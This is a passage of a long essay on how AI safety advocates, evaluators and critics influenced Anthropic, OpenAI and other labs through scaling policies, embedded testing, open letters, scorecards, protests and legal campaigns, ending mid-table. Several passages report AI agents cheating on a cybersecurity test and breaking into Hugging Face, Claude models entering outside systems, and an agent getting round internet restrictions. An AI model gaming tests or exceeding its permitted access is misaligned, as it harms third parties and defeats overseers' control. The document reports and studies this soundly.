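In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer make a good case that a new model's help with biological or chemical weapons posed little risk. To resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, Anthropic had to build filters into its products, keep their running costs down, deal with complaints when they blocked harmless questions, and get partners who sold its models to run them too. This took work from many busy teams that disagreed about the danger. Karnofsky, by then an employee, thinks the policy's published goal helped because missing it would have embarrassed the company. He believes Anthropic's defences would have been weaker without something very like the policy, though he is unsure they were worth all the effort.

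He is less positive about security. The policy pushed staff to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, perhaps instead of making duller improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Anthropic also made the rule easier to meet just before it applied. In May 2025, the month it introduced the new safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its log of changes to the policy.

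The log also records lapses under the first version. Anthropic completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Admitting a three-day delay suggests staff took the rules seriously. But in both cases, Anthropic itself decided whether to change a requirement it had trouble with.

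### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, removed the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not.

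Anthropic still promises to delay, but only under demanding conditions. It must have, or be about to have, a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or that doubles the pace of AI progress. It must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise would therefore never apply in a close race, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

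Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for the change for about a year. He gave several reasons:

- The next safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to provide this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down nearly as much.
- A pause by Anthropic alone would probably persuade nobody. Nine months after it could no longer show that the weapons risk was low, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that it was high, despite running a large randomised trial. Karnofsky expected to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where an alarm would look like crying wolf.
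- Some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity to get ahead.
- The pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a very damaging pause, so staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not.

He maintained that he had never wanted careful companies to slow down while others carried on, and that the original aims were to speed up work on safeguards and prepare the way for regulation. METR's suggested exception for competitors supports his account, but Anthropic's 2023 statements do not, and he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

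The first and third reasons repeat the argument DeepMind's founders used for building AI. GovAI, a research organisation that grew out of Bostrom's institute, gives Anthropic's version in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which is that less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic could have used the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge. Karnofsky agreed that the lack of regulation was not recent news and said the company changed the policy mainly because of what it had learned from using it.

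The fourth reason is the most original, and probably the most damaging to the idea of voluntary policies. A company that grades its own models and faces the consequences of a bad grade has an incentive to grade generously. Removing the consequences makes honesty easier, but it also removes much of the point of grading. The other remedy is to have outsiders do the grading, which Anthropic has only partly adopted. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review it. Review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model as capable as those in the promise to delay and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers, who may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. In 2017, people behind the original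 idea had ties of this kind to future founders of Anthropic.

### What the critics say

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when he complained that Anthropic was speeding up AI. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Promises made in conversation rarely leave a record, but the written policy and the letter to the British government are on record.

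One critic argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and in 2023 some people doubted that anything in it would ever stop the company. But most readers expected revisions to thresholds and safeguards, and an Anthropic employee who had spent three years at MIRI had defended the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. After the change, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him and includes a reader's question about where he had called the policy empty in advance.

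Others objected that political will depends partly on what companies say. If competition was forcing Anthropic to give up a safety measure, they argued, it should have said so as loudly as possible and called for everyone to pause. Karnofsky did write that the world cannot leave the matter to companies, but one reader complained that this was a single sentence two-thirds of the way through a very long post. Another argued that Karnofsky was a poor choice to judge whether a costly promise was worth keeping, because he stood to become very rich through his wife's shares.

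The policies also had a downside for the safety movement. One critic guessed that about 60 per cent of its talent and money had gone into testing and conditional commitments rather than into asking governments to slow AI down directly. A METR employee disputed how many experienced researchers METR had taken, and Karnofsky replied that governments had shown even less interest in an immediate pause. If the critic's guess, made in an argument, is even roughly right, the advocates influenced the companies, but the companies' willingness to adopt METR's idea also affected the advocates' priorities. A defender of the 2023 policy conceded that it had depended on leading to regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

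### Outside testing

Research organisations also influence the labs by testing their models. Before it proposed the policies, ARC Evals tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could survive and copy themselves. For years, outside testers usually got a short period with a nearly finished model, and the developer set the terms. Such a test can find a dangerous ability, but it reveals little about how the company trains its models or what they do when the company uses them internally.

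The limits of giving outsiders only a short time with a finished model became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and that METR was also investigating cases of Claude models getting into outside organisations' systems. METR wants to investigate such incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Outsiders with only brief access to a finished model cannot interview staff or see how the company trained it.

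In September, Dario Amodei promised to put outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessments.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess, which would seem to rule Accenture out. The non-profits that Anthropic was talking to would use their own money, as METR's funding rules require. This protects them from pressure from Anthropic but leaves them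 dependent on donors, many of whom belong to the same safety community.

METR later got much better terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR staff cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

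These terms came from bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

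On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code, data and training results, but only for agreed questions, models and periods. They can speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but not because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

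The other three firms have different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Menlo Ventures has invested in both Goodfire and Anthropic, so one of OpenAI's evaluators has a backer that profits when a competitor of OpenAI does well.

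Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House accord without mentioning that promise. He is right about the access, at least for Apollo, because employees can normally talk to colleagues no one has selected for them.

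Anthropic and OpenAI have old links to the testing organisations, but it is hard to say how far those links explain these arrangements, because both companies had also just had to admit that their agents had broken into other people's systems. California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents, in the same week that OpenAI announced its pilot. The suit can hardly have caused the agreements, since negotiating with four organisations must have taken more than a few days, but the threat of legal action may have sped them up. The evaluators had spent years developing tests and asking for better access, so they were ready when the companies needed credible outsiders to examine their systems. METR will now work inside both labs and can compare the access each gives it.

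## Open letters, scorecards, protests and legal campaigns

METR gained access to the labs because it could test their models. Most advocacy organisations lack a comparable skill, so they have tried to influence founders in public, through open letters, published grades, protests and complaints to state officials. Founders have often signed warnings but rarely anything that would oblige them to stop. The campaign over OpenAI's legal structure won the largest concession, and it relied on officials who could have blocked the company's plans.

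### Four open letters

| Letter | Organisers | Request | Company leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | FLI | All labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Musk; Emad Mostaque of Stability AI |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
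| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | No head of the three frontier labs |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Lab employees, with support from two non-profits | The American government helps to develop ways of slowing AI | Amodei and four other Anthropic founders; Legg; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

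Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), after consulting Stuart Russell, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). To argue for a pause, they cited OpenAI's own recent statement that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied, "That point is now," and wanted governments to impose a pause if the labs would not stop.

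The letter collected 31,810 signatures, though pranksters added some false names before its official release. FLI believed the labs would like a pause and kept going only because of competition. Hassabis, at least, disagreed. He told Mallaby that a six-month pause would bind only the people who signed, that nobody could monitor it, and that China would have to join. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving while research stood still. In 2023 the leading developers were few and knew each other, but far more people would be able to build a dangerous system when the pause ended. Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought six months was far too short.

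No lab announced a pause in response to the letter. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not say the letter had prompted this decision, and he criticised it as short on technical detail. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before FLI published the letter, and xAI released its first chatbot that November. A pause at GPT-4's level would have held OpenAI back while newcomers caught up, so Musk had little to lose by signing and could have benefited.

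The letter was still being cited in politics in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders quoted its call for a moratorium to support a bill against building new data centres. FLI had not proposed such a restriction.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis told Mallaby that he thought hard before signing and would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict those, such as Yann LeCun at Meta, who claimed there was no risk at all.

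In the following year, the three labs promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies. All three also released more capable models. The statement may have made the promises easier to get, but American and British officials were talking to the companies before it appeared. It probably did more to persuade politicians that the subject was respectable than to change the signatories' views, since Altman and Hassabis had been describing the danger for years.

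### Why a founder signs one text and not another

Founders who sign a warning only have to defend an opinion, but those who sign a call for a pause have to stop work or explain why they haven't. The 2023 extinction statement set no task or deadline, while the pause letter set both for every lab. The 2025 statement called for a ban on the product that several companies openly said they were trying to build.

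Competition makes promises even harder to keep. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each value racing while the other slows down at 4, both slowing down at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing down alone at 1. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 by slowing down together. Now suppose inspectors can catch a lab that races and impose a penalty worth 2. If the other lab slows down, racing is now worth 2 and slowing down is worth 3. If the other lab races, racing is worth 0 and slowing down is worth 1, so slowing down is better in both cases.

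In 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and argued that if they all committed, each would be under less pressure. But there were no inspectors to verify a pause, so founders who signed would have had to trust their rivals.

According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), another reason a pause made little sense in 2023 is that the labs could not have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious argument about alignment research, but it is weaker against the letter because FLI also wanted the time for auditing, liability rules and new regulators, none of which depended on having a more deceptive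 model to study.

Both explanations fit the signatures of 2023. The sacrifice a promise requires explains more of what happened in October 2025, when the heads of the labs declined to sign the second FLI statement even though models could already work as agents for hours. They could also have had honest objections to a ban that would not end without a scientific consensus, which might never come.

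### The ban on superintelligence

FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed the statement on the day of its release. The total later passed 134,000. Signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. FLI's newsletter listed Mostaque among the company executives who signed. It also reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed, so some employees were willing to back a ban that their employers would not.

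FLI released an American opinion poll at the same time. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the unregulated development then under way. Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes further than the poll does, because someone who rejects unregulated development may still want American companies to build superintelligence first under strict rules, or may have no opinion.

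A year later, no frontier lab had accepted a ban. The statement's main achievement was a coalition from both political parties, which could matter to legislators even if it did not persuade founders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the coalition the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

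Two non-profits supported the letter, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. They were Guidelight AI Standards, which works on standards and assessments for frontier developers, and Encode, which began as a youth campaign for AI regulation and had fought OpenAI over its restructuring a year earlier. Nobody appears to have published what the letter cost or who paid for it. According to its *Donate* page, Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier labs, but has received donations from ordinary employees at all of those labs. Its other funders include FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving. Some of the letter's outside support therefore came from a group with old funding ties to the safety movement, but Encode could not have produced more than a thousand signatures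 from the labs without real agreement there.

That agreement was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a first-day count by Andrew Trask, who took each company's staff size from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

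LinkedIn is only a rough guide to how many people a company employs, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. A signature from Google may be stronger evidence of worry than one from Anthropic, because Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, while Google employees could be less sure of their company's approval. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

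Mowshowitz's list of leading signatories did not include Altman or Hassabis, but OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim, saying the world may at some point need to pace AI's progress. Anthropic supported the letter outright, despite its earlier policy of not signing petitions. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reports that Ilya Sutskever also signed. He wrote that such an effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

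Mowshowitz attributed this success to the wording. The organisers separated preparing to act from acting, chose "pacing" over "pause" and did not spell out the threat of extinction, so employees who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could all sign. Nate Soares of MIRI thought they had compromised too much. He objected that calling a good future "not guaranteed" was too mild for a technology that some experts think will probably destroy civilisation, and said engineers would close a bridge with a far lower risk of collapse. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines that replace humanity, so readers and signatories could interpret it differently. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it worth accepting to get the signatures.

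*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) linked the letter to alarm over the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed only days before. David Krueger, who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that many signatories probably felt a general unease that had several causes. The organisers must have begun work before OpenAI's disclosure, but the news may have persuaded hesitant colleagues to sign.

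### What the labs did after July 2026

Advocates and legislators quickly asked for more than the letter had. Within about a week, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed domestic rules. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and let third parties verify it, because AI would probably move faster than governments.

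OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got round the restrictions on its internet access. These pauses were real sacrifices, but the companies attributed them to their own security failures, which would have been reason enough to stop without any open letters.

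Amodei's essay in September went further than *Pacing the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models without halting training. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet. Both reasons come from events and Anthropic's own research. He mentioned FLI's 2023 letter only to say it had been premature.

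His plan follows the same pattern as the open letters. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting embedded evaluators, which means giving up some privacy and convenience. Limiting the speed of progress would be a much larger sacrifice, and he made that depend on other companies, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law without the government's help. Other leading developers backed the essay, but *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) found that policymakers' reactions were mixed. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) pointed to other forces still pushing the industry to accelerate.

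The advocates had probably made Amodei's position easier to hold by spending years developing the vocabulary and, in METR's case, the capacity to carry out inspections. But he changed his mind about timing because of evidence from the AI systems themselves.

### FLI's report cards

FLI also publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies. FLI's staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to each company. A panel of outside experts then uses this evidence to grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. FLI averages the panel's grades on the US grade-point scale, which runs from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

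| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D- |

No company got better than a D for existential safety in either edition. The panel reasoned that the companies expected to build systems more capable than people within years but had not published a credible plan for controlling them. This criticism is hard to answer because many people at the companies agree with it.

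The panels are independent of the companies but not of the safety movement. Their members have included Russell and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode. A C+ also depends on how much the panel values publishing documents, and a company that publishes more doesn't necessarily have safer products. A secretive developer may take precautions that outsiders can't see, although they have no reason to assume it does.

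Companies have responded to the index most clearly by answering its questionnaire. FLI said five leading companies had taken part for the December 2025 edition. Refusing looks bad when a competitor has replied, and disclosure improves the grade, so the index may be better at getting companies to share information than at changing what they do. Meta rose from an F in the first edition, in December 2024, to a D the next July, after publishing its first safety policy. But the deadline agreed at Seoul is enough to explain when Meta published it. No company appears to have said publicly that a bad grade made it change a safety practice.

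### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI has built groups in more than 15 countries on roughly $600,000 since 2023. It mainly wants to reach politicians. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support, and protests are one way to show that support.

PauseAI has also targeted individual companies. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it normally published. It published a short report about three weeks later and a longer one soon after that. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The protest came too late to have caused either report, though it may have made any later delay more embarrassing for Google.

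In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist who had helped found the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He demanded that the company stop trying to build dangerously powerful AI and asked Amodei to meet him. Days later Michael Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They made a smaller demand, that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. Trazzi stopped after about a week on medical grounds, Sheremet lasted a little over two weeks and Reichstadter about a month.

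Neither company gave the strikers what they asked for. Google DeepMind told reporters that people would hold different views on AI and that safety was a top priority. Anthropic made no public concession, and Amodei did not meet Reichstadter.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. This was close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had wanted. But he was answering an interviewer's direct question, and he had set the same condition since 2023, when he told Mallaby that the whole world would have to stop. The strike may have helped get people asking about a pause, though it is unlikely to have changed his answer.

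Public pressure has also carried risks for the movement. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because it believed someone once associated with Stop AI had threatened them. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence. In 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary language from "doomers". The book predicts extinction but does not call for violence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act by law. Still, attacks like this give companies a reason to treat protesters as a security problem.

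Some groups now pay to reach people who would never join a protest. The British non-profit ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew little more than 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, but one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. FLI has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. So founders may face growing public anger about AI that has little to do with extinction, the danger the advocates care about most.

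### The fight over OpenAI's structure

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the kind of company Anthropic already was. The non-profit would receive shares and fund causes such as health and education, but would no longer control the company. Investors wanted a more conventional structure, and some had the right to take their money back if OpenAI did not adopt one.

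Opponents could do little in court themselves, because in most American states only the attorney general can normally enforce a charity's purpose. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Two coalitions therefore wrote to the attorneys general of those states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta.

The first coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, consisted of more than 50 Californian charities and labour groups, with the San Francisco Foundation among its leaders. Its main concern was the non-profit's assets. OpenAI had grown with the help of tax exemptions and a charitable promise, so the coalition wanted the state to value those assets independently and put them under a charity free of the company's influence. The second coalition, Not For Private Gain, formed around an April 2025 open letter from former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI scientists, including Hinton, and focused mainly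 on the non-profit's control of the company. The signatories argued that no amount of money could make up for losing that control, because the non-profit's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and its power to restrain the company was its best means of doing so. They asked the attorneys general to block the plan.

On 5 May, less than two weeks after that letter, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Under the final agreement, reached in October 2025, the non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. The non-profit's safety committee got the power to stop a release, and the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits,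 when deciding safety and security questions.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted too. It removed the cap on investors' returns, and the non-profit is less independent because nearly the same people sit on its board and the company's. EyesOnOpenAI had asked for a separate charity but did not get one.

This is still the best evidence in this history that public campaigning changed a lab's conduct. OpenAI had published its original plan, so the change is on record, and the company said it made the change because of outside pressure. But the campaigners share the credit. Jennings was already reviewing OpenAI's plans in 2024, before the coalitions wrote, and Musk's lawsuit threatened to delay or undo the restructuring. The attorneys general had the power to stop OpenAI, which could otherwise have ignored the letters as easily as the labs had ignored the call for a pause. The campaigners probably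 helped most by supplying legal arguments and making it politically awkward to approve the plan quietly.

Many of the campaigners had no connection with AI safety. The consumer group Public Citizen had asked Bonta in January 2024 to examine OpenAI's charitable status, and the Californian charities would have worried about the assets whatever product the company made. Safety advocates contributed the argument about control, and the final terms on safety resemble their demands more than the charities'.

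### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI was fighting Musk in court throughout the campaign, and in 2025 it used that case to subpoena documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, FLI and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had documented the restructuring.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's requests included his private messages with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then promoting SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics of its lobbying. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of practically everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring. He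 later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's effort to stop the restructuring. OpenAI suspected that Musk was financing some of its critics and wanted to know who had paid them. Kwon said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that deputies often deliver them. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk had funded them.

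OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about money. Musk was suing it while building a competitor, and he had financed one of the subpoenaed groups, FLI, in 2015. Encode's list of funders includes FLI but not Musk. OpenAI could have covered all this by asking about donations, without demanding Encode's messages about a state law or the names of the Midas Project's contacts, so the breadth of the demands supports the recipients' complaint. Even a subpoena with an innocent purpose costs OpenAI little but can hurt a group with a handful of staff, which has to pay lawyers and reassure frightened sources.

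During the dispute, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that what the company was doing did not "seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Nine months later he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that Encode had helped to support, and OpenAI endorsed its aim.

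## Gifts from AI company wealth to safety organisations

OpenAI used its subpoenas to find out who was funding its critics. Over the next few years, some of that funding may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 set a public price for the shares held by its founders and staff, who have promised much of this wealth to charity. Some of it will probably go to organisations that advise Anthropic, test its models or campaign to restrain it. Almost all of the promised money has yet to be granted, and the share that will go to AI safety is unknown.

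### Three channels at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares into it. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives this as 5 per cent of all the shares the company had issued or promised by the end of June. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Anthropic's management and board will therefore decide what to do with the shares unless the company sets other rules, whereas trustees would decide at an independent charity. Anthropic has promised to say more about the fund's governance.

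Anthropic's fund may do little for safety organisations. Anthropic says its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new 'public benefit'* quotes two possibilities from the announcement: large donations to traditional non-profits and "direct distributions to specific populations". The announcement's main example of a problem to address is AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. The fund could still make a grant to a group like METR, but its full value should not be counted as money for AI safety.

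The second channel is Anthropic's employees, about half of whom have pledged some of their shares to charity. The company matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. According to an Associated Press report on KSL, it pays the match in Class N stock, the same non-voting class that Amazon and Google hold, so these gifts will not give charities any say in how Anthropic is run. Employees choose the causes, and the match presumably goes to the same ones.

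The third channel is the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei presented the pledge as a response to inequality. According to *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thought rich people had an obligation to help prevent it. Inequality is a different concern from losing control of AI, and it could lead him to fund very different charities. The prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled how much they will give, when, or to whom.

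Critics of the Giving Pledge, under which Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and many other billionaires promised most of their wealth to charity, say that most signatories have not yet followed through. Anthropic's founders may do better. Amodei was giving to charity as a student, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that when they shared a car as doctoral students, they discussed which causes could do the most good. However, giving away $10,000 as a student is weak evidence that someone will give away $16 billion. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that he expects people at Anthropic to honour their promises eventually, partly because they will have more money than they could sensibly leave to their children.

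### What the commitments are worth

On the first day of trading, TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, leaving out the founders. Canelakes puts the employee pledges at about $23 billion and the matching shares at about $53 billion. Dividing each by $95 gives roughly 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching shares.

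The same two numbers indicate who made the pledges. If *s* is the number of pledged shares, in millions, that attract the 3-for-1 match, the remaining 242 − *s* attract one share each:

3*s* + (242 − *s*) = 558

This gives *s* = 158, so longer-serving employees made about 65 per cent of the pledges. Because each share they pledged brings three more, they account for about 632 million of the 800 million shares in this channel, or 79 per cent. The published figures are rounded, so these results are approximate.

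That 79 per cent matters because most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so the match gives the greatest weight to the people most likely to care about AI safety. Advocates who drew people into the field before they joined Anthropic may therefore have helped decide where tens of billions of dollars go. But those recruits might have given to the same causes anyway.

The whole estimate is in shares, so its value changes with the share price. finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie im Höhenflug* (2026) reports a record close of $121.04 on 3 December. The table applies that price to the same numbers of shares. The founders' figure is based on the Associated Press's valuation of their pledge at $112 billion at the offering price of $83, which implies about 1.35 billion shares.

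| Channel | Shares | Value at $95 | Value at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
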